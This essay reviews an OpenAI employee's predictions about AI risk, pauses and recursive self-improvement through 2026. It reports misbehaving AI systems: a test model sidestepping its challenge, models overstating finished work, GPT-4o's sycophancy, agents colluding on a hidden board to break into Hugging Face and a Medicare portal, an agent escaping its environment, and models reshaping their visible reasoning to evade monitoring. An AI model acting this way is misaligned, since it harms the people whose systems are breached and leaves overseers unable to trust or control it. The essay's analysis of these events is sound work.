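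roon did not ignore the awkward test results. In one, o1-preview was supposed to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and instead it started a new container (a sealed-off software environment) with a command that printed the text. roon compared the feeling to having a child whose exploits make you proud and whom you also wish you could control better. In other tests, researchers told o1 to pursue its goal by any means, and it misbehaved about 1 percent of the time, as roon remembered it. roon argued that they'd had to try hard to get even that, and that a model following such an instruction isn't strictly misaligned. This is a reasonable defense of o1. It is less comforting about agents that carry out millions of tasks, where a failure rate far below 1 percent would still mean a lot of failures.

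Shapira thought character was the wrong thing to look at. Developers optimize models to score well on tests, and he expected a sufficiently capable model to do whatever raises the score, in character or not. He also worried that training resembles use less and less, because although practice chats are much like real ones, nothing in training is much like running a company. roon replied that even ordinary chats often stray far from the training data and that models tend to extrapolate in a benevolent direction. But roon conceded that with enough optimization pressure and no guardrails, "you will likely come to misalign a model," and that an AI would have to be better aligned than any human, because there might be no group of equals able to restrain it.

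They disagreed about goal-seeking in a similar way. Shapira argued that an AI pursuing a task will find that more single-minded helpers get better results, and that this leads irreversibly to systems that seize resources. roon replied that Shapira could use money too but doesn't run scams. roon expected many superintelligent systems to compete and watch one another, as trading firms do under an exchange and a regulator, without guaranteeing that they would balance out. roon also thought defense depended on the "good guys" reaching superintelligence first, so that their systems could patch security holes before terrorists found them. roon called this a delicate plan, like "balancing several razor wires," which is hard to reconcile with a 99 percent chance of avoiding total disaster.

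roon thought it was too late to pause AI development, even if PauseAI controlled every company in the Bay Area, and that no international law was strong enough unless some terrible event changed what was politically possible. roon did favor an agreed monitoring framework, public testing of what models can do, and bans on certain AI weapons. Shapira granted that he too would press ahead if his p(doom) were 1 percent. He didn't need to concede this, because a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths. Labenz was right to ask how much risk the companies expect everyone else to accept. roon signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, so this position also shifted later.

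The strongest evidence against alignment by default came from reinforcement learning, the training method that had kept AGI on course. It rewards any result that passes the check, so a trick that fools the check earns the same reward as honest work. In the 2025 conversation with Zvi, Labenz summarized him as saying that this kind of training appears to make models less aligned in fundamental ways. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes how this shows up in everyday use, with models overselling their work, playing down problems and claiming to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. These behaviors aren't bids for power, so they don't refute roon's low estimate of doom. But they are what Shapira predicted models would do with tests, and good behavior in chat turned out to be a poor guide to how agents behave.

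### GPT-4o

In the spring of 2024, roon wrote that anyone who accepts the "capabilities vs alignment framing" becomes "mind killed." The criticism has some merit, because teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both more useful and better behaved, so the work doesn't divide neatly into capabilities and alignment. Zvi accepted that the two overlap but thought people should still ask which one a given piece of work advances more.

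OpenAI soon supplied an example in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. Altman admitted that it had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*), and the company withdrew the update. OpenAI had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release. The episode also limits what anyone can conclude from roon's remark, a year earlier, that every worry about deployment had proved wrong. A few false alarms are little evidence about the next release, and worry about this one would have been justified.

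On November 6, 2025, roon posted, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon." roon later deleted the post, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives its wording and date. On the same day, according to Fortune (2025), lawyers filed seven lawsuits in California alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and harmful delusions, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings. It is not known whether roon had the lawsuits in mind.

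The second half of the post was a wish rather than a forecast, although it came true. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, ninety-nine days after the post. The company had already tried to remove the model when GPT-5 came out, but brought it back because some paying users protested. roon's remark was therefore closer to OpenAI's own position than it sounds.

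"Insufficiently aligned" is easier to test. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, and had a language model score the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
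| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o was the most careful of the three about advice and the worst at noticing danger. When a minor began to disclose self-harm, it scored 3.6 for recognizing the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. The combined safety scores did not differ significantly. The study didn't measure flattery, the best-known complaint. Keeman and Keeman also used GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer service, which may not have offered the version people were using in ChatGPT. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the last ChatGPT version.

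roon's judgment is partly borne out. GPT-4o had a serious weakness at the moments when a vulnerable user most needed it not to, but it wasn't worse across the board. The post also sits awkwardly with what roon had told Shapira eleven months earlier. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and it was the ordinary, friendly kind of chatbot whose behavior roon had offered as grounds for optimism.

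## 2026: self-improving AI and support for slowing down

On June 7, 2026, roon called the moment "the eve of RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and welcomed growing support for conditional pauses, in which AI developers agree to stop or slow down if the others do too or if some other stated condition is met. Eighteen months earlier, roon had told Shapira that it was too late to pause. Now roon argued that having a way to slow down reduces anxiety and might bring good outcomes sooner.

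Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later described a way that slowing down might bring AI's benefits sooner. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, published on September 6, he expected AI progress to depend more and more on whether developers trust their ability to monitor their models. If a company won't use a model it can't monitor, spending a few months on monitoring could let people benefit from that model earlier. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

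The policy writer Dean Ball objected that the conditions were undefined. A condition such as "if AI becomes dangerous" leaves a company much more room to decide that the moment hasn't come than "if a model completes 90 percent of this list of research tasks unaided" does. Others complained that such promises are easy to make. Suppose three companies each promise to pause if the other two do. If one backs out, the other two are no longer bound. But if all three are sincere and can check on one another, the promises bind them all at once, so the value of a conditional pause depends mostly on how well the companies can check on one another.

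Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, pointed to limits on data and computing power. An AI that writes experiments instantly still has to wait for chips to run them. If half of a project's time is spent waiting, instant coding can at most double its pace. This objection applies to the "eve of RSI" as much as to the pause. Evidence on it came in November.

### How close RSI was

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as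 Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, the pace without AI's help would have been 1.2 times the old one.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. On Barnett's objection, though, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

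Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that such benchmarks reveal much about RSI, because they mostly pose problems whose answers a computer can check, and developers train models on that kind of problem. Salvaggio describes a study in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but persisted with approaches that had obviously failed, so they weren't ready to run a research program by themselves.

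OpenAI's own numbers are similarly mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on the same day as Pachocki's essay, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company was aiming for a full automated researcher by March 2028. Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of their own, though this figure doesn't measure the quality of the agents' work.

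Two months later the company published some success rates in a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75 percent of the complex coding tasks that involved inference, the running of a trained model. If a project needed eight of the two-to-four-hour tasks in a row, and agents had a 46 percent chance at each, they would complete it about once in 500 attempts. A person who catches failures along the way greatly improves those odds. OpenAI's researchers work roughly this way, and people there still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

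"The eve of RSI" is partly borne out. If RSI only means that AI noticeably speeds up the making of better AI, it had probably begun by June, and roon was a little late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15, five weeks after the post, had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Full RSI, in which AI improves itself without people, hadn't happened by early December. Pachocki strongly expected current progress to continue into RSI and cited internal results, but he and roon work at the same company, so his agreement isn't independent confirmation.

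### A thousandfold gain in efficiency

roon also claimed that 1,000-fold efficiency gains remain in deep learning, the method behind all these models. A gain of that size would let developers train a model for $1 million that now takes $1 billion of computing. On June 10 roon wrote of a 10,000-fold difference. A difference between two systems isn't necessarily a gain that anyone can achieve, but the same arithmetic gives the time needed to close it.

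Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold efficiency gain takes ln 1,000 / ln 3, or about 6.3 years. Doubling the pace of research would make the gain ninefold each year and halve the time. The table also shows the lower and higher speeds that METR would not have found surprising.

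| Pace of research | Yearly gain | Time to 1,000-fold | Time to 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 3-fold | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.3 times as fast | 4.2-fold | 4.8 years | 6.4 years |
| Twice as fast | 9-fold | 3.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 3 times as fast | 27-fold | 2.1 years | 2.8 years |

Counting from June 2026, the 1,000-fold gain would arrive in the fall of 2032 at the historical pace and in the summer of 2029 at twice that pace. But METR measured gains in ability, which come from larger computers as well as better methods. If each had supplied half of past progress and only the methods sped up, the methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. That would put Anthropic in the bottom row.

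The table is based on a single speedup that then holds steady. With RSI, each improvement would help produce the next. If the pace doubled every year, the yearly gains would be 3-fold, 9-fold and 81-fold, for a total gain of almost 2,200-fold in three years. The pace could also slow if researchers found the easy improvements first and each later one took more work.

The arithmetic can't show that a 1,000-fold gain is possible. A child learns to talk from perhaps 100 million words, while developers train models on trillions, which suggests that a large gain may be possible. But evolution prepared the child's brain for language, so the comparison may exaggerate how much a better training method could save. Because roon's claim has no deadline, it is still open, and a decade of slow progress would be evidence against it but wouldn't refute it.

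### Chinese open models

roon also claimed in June that American models were pulling away from Chinese open ones, whose weights anyone can download. By December they hadn't pulled very far. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI had estimated much the same average lag for open models in October 2025. The two estimates use different benchmarks, so they could hide a modest change in either direction, and the gap may have widened for a while around June. In cybersecurity it was larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* appeared in October 2026.

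Measuring the gap in months may be unfair to roon. If the leading companies now progress twice as fast as before, a three-month lag contains as much improvement as a six-month lag used to, so the Americans could be pulling away in ability while the gap in time stays the same. This is the best case for the claim, and it assumes that METR's estimate for one company applies to the others. If the claim is about the gap in time, it is wrong on the evidence so far.

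The size of the lead also affects how much of a setback a pause would be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, although the companies' unreleased models probably give them a longer one.

### Moral agents and fast chips

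In July roon posted that "tool AI" would lose to systems that see themselves as moral agents. Tool AI means a system that carries out instructions and has no values of its own. Pachocki similarly distinguishes goal alignment, where an AI tries to do what it was told, from value alignment, where its principles still guide it when its orders are unclear or the situation is new. He considers value alignment more important in the long run.

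The summer's worst incident shows why instructions may not be enough, because the agents involved had learned a rule without learning its purpose. In July, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had been communicating on a message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Pachocki noted that the agents respected one boundary, by not trying to manipulate people, but did other things that were plainly out of bounds.

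A system with a moral self-image would not necessarily have behaved better. Pachocki warns that a model whose thoughts seem aligned can learn, with enough training on very hard goals, to adjust those thoughts until they justify whatever achieves the goal. People who are hypocrites in this way are often harder to correct than people who merely follow bad orders. A moral agent might also refuse a legitimate order to shut down. The word "lose" in roon's prediction could refer to sales, safety or a contest between AIs, so no event would clearly settle whether he was right.

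In August roon warned that misaligned models running on faster chips could act too quickly for people to stop them. Suppose a security team takes an hour to notice an intruder and cut off its access, and an AI agent does a skilled person's day of work in that hour. On chips ten times as fast, the agent would do two working weeks of work in the same hour, leaving the team far more damage to undo. In the discussion that followed, roon partly conceded to Rohan Anil, a machine learning researcher, so the post seems best read as a worry rather than a firm forecast.

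Pachocki wants other AIs to guard against rogue agents in real time, and he calls the need for such defenses the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. But OpenAI has mainly monitored its models by reading the reasoning they write out before they act, and he reports that the company can rely on this less and less. Newer models can do more without writing anything out, and they are better at manipulating their own reasoning.

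By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government didn't hear about it until September. Faster chips did not contribute to that delay. These cases support roon's broader fear that agents can act before anyone responds, but they are weak evidence for the part about faster chips, which remains unresolved.

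### Pacing the frontier

By October, roon's profile carried the line "we must pace the frontier." Amodei had titled a September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but the phrase was already in circulation by then. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July open letter that roon signed, asked the US government to pace AI development. It had 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI and other AI companies, including Pachocki's.

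In August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*. About two weeks later it released GPT-6 Astra. Three days after that, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. At a staff meeting reported on September 11, Sam Altman talked about coordinating a pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. In a reply quoted by Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*, Altman then publicly agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier" and added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

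Some of the promises did require companies to give something up. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its closed training environment. The company said the competitive disadvantage was real, but the benefit is harder to find. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company's delay does little if its research continues on a smaller scale and its rivals carry on, which is the usual argument for pausing only if everyone joins.

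On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that a developer show it has adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the two want to measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. This measure partly answers Ball's complaint about undefined conditions, but Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

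roon's own argument from 2022 also suggests that perplexity is a risky measure. Because so little text is mathematical, a model could learn to do mathematics while its perplexity improved by only half a percent, which would hardly move it toward the limit. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because it can greatly improve a model's reasoning without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

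### Whether roon changed sides

Part of roon's 2024 position is consistent with his support for slowing down in 2026. He had argued that AGI would arrive with or without any particular person, which doesn't rule out whole companies agreeing to slow down. He had also advised people to save their worry for things they could control, and in 2026 he welcomed a pause partly because it would give them some control.

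However, roon reversed his view on whether anyone could slow AI down. In 2024 he had written that if he felt no control, nobody else should. That December he treated a pause as out of reach, except that some terrible event might change what was politically possible. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify, but it happened in July, a month after roon had welcomed conditional pauses. Most of the 19 cases that OpenAI later disclosed date from May or June, and roon may have heard about some of them at work before the public did. Otherwise, the most likely reason for his change is the one in the post itself, that AI was about to start improving itself. A conditional pause also fits roon's earlier hope that the "good guys" would reach superintelligence first, since it doesn't require them to stop while everyone else continues.

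roon was ahead of OpenAI in public by about ten weeks, counting from the June post to the company's announcement in August. That doesn't show that roon influenced the decision, and the June post welcomed support that was already growing among other people. By October the company's chief executive and chief scientist had both called for a slower pace, so the line in roon's profile carried little professional risk. The June post is better evidence of what roon believed, because roon wrote it before the company had publicly taken that side.
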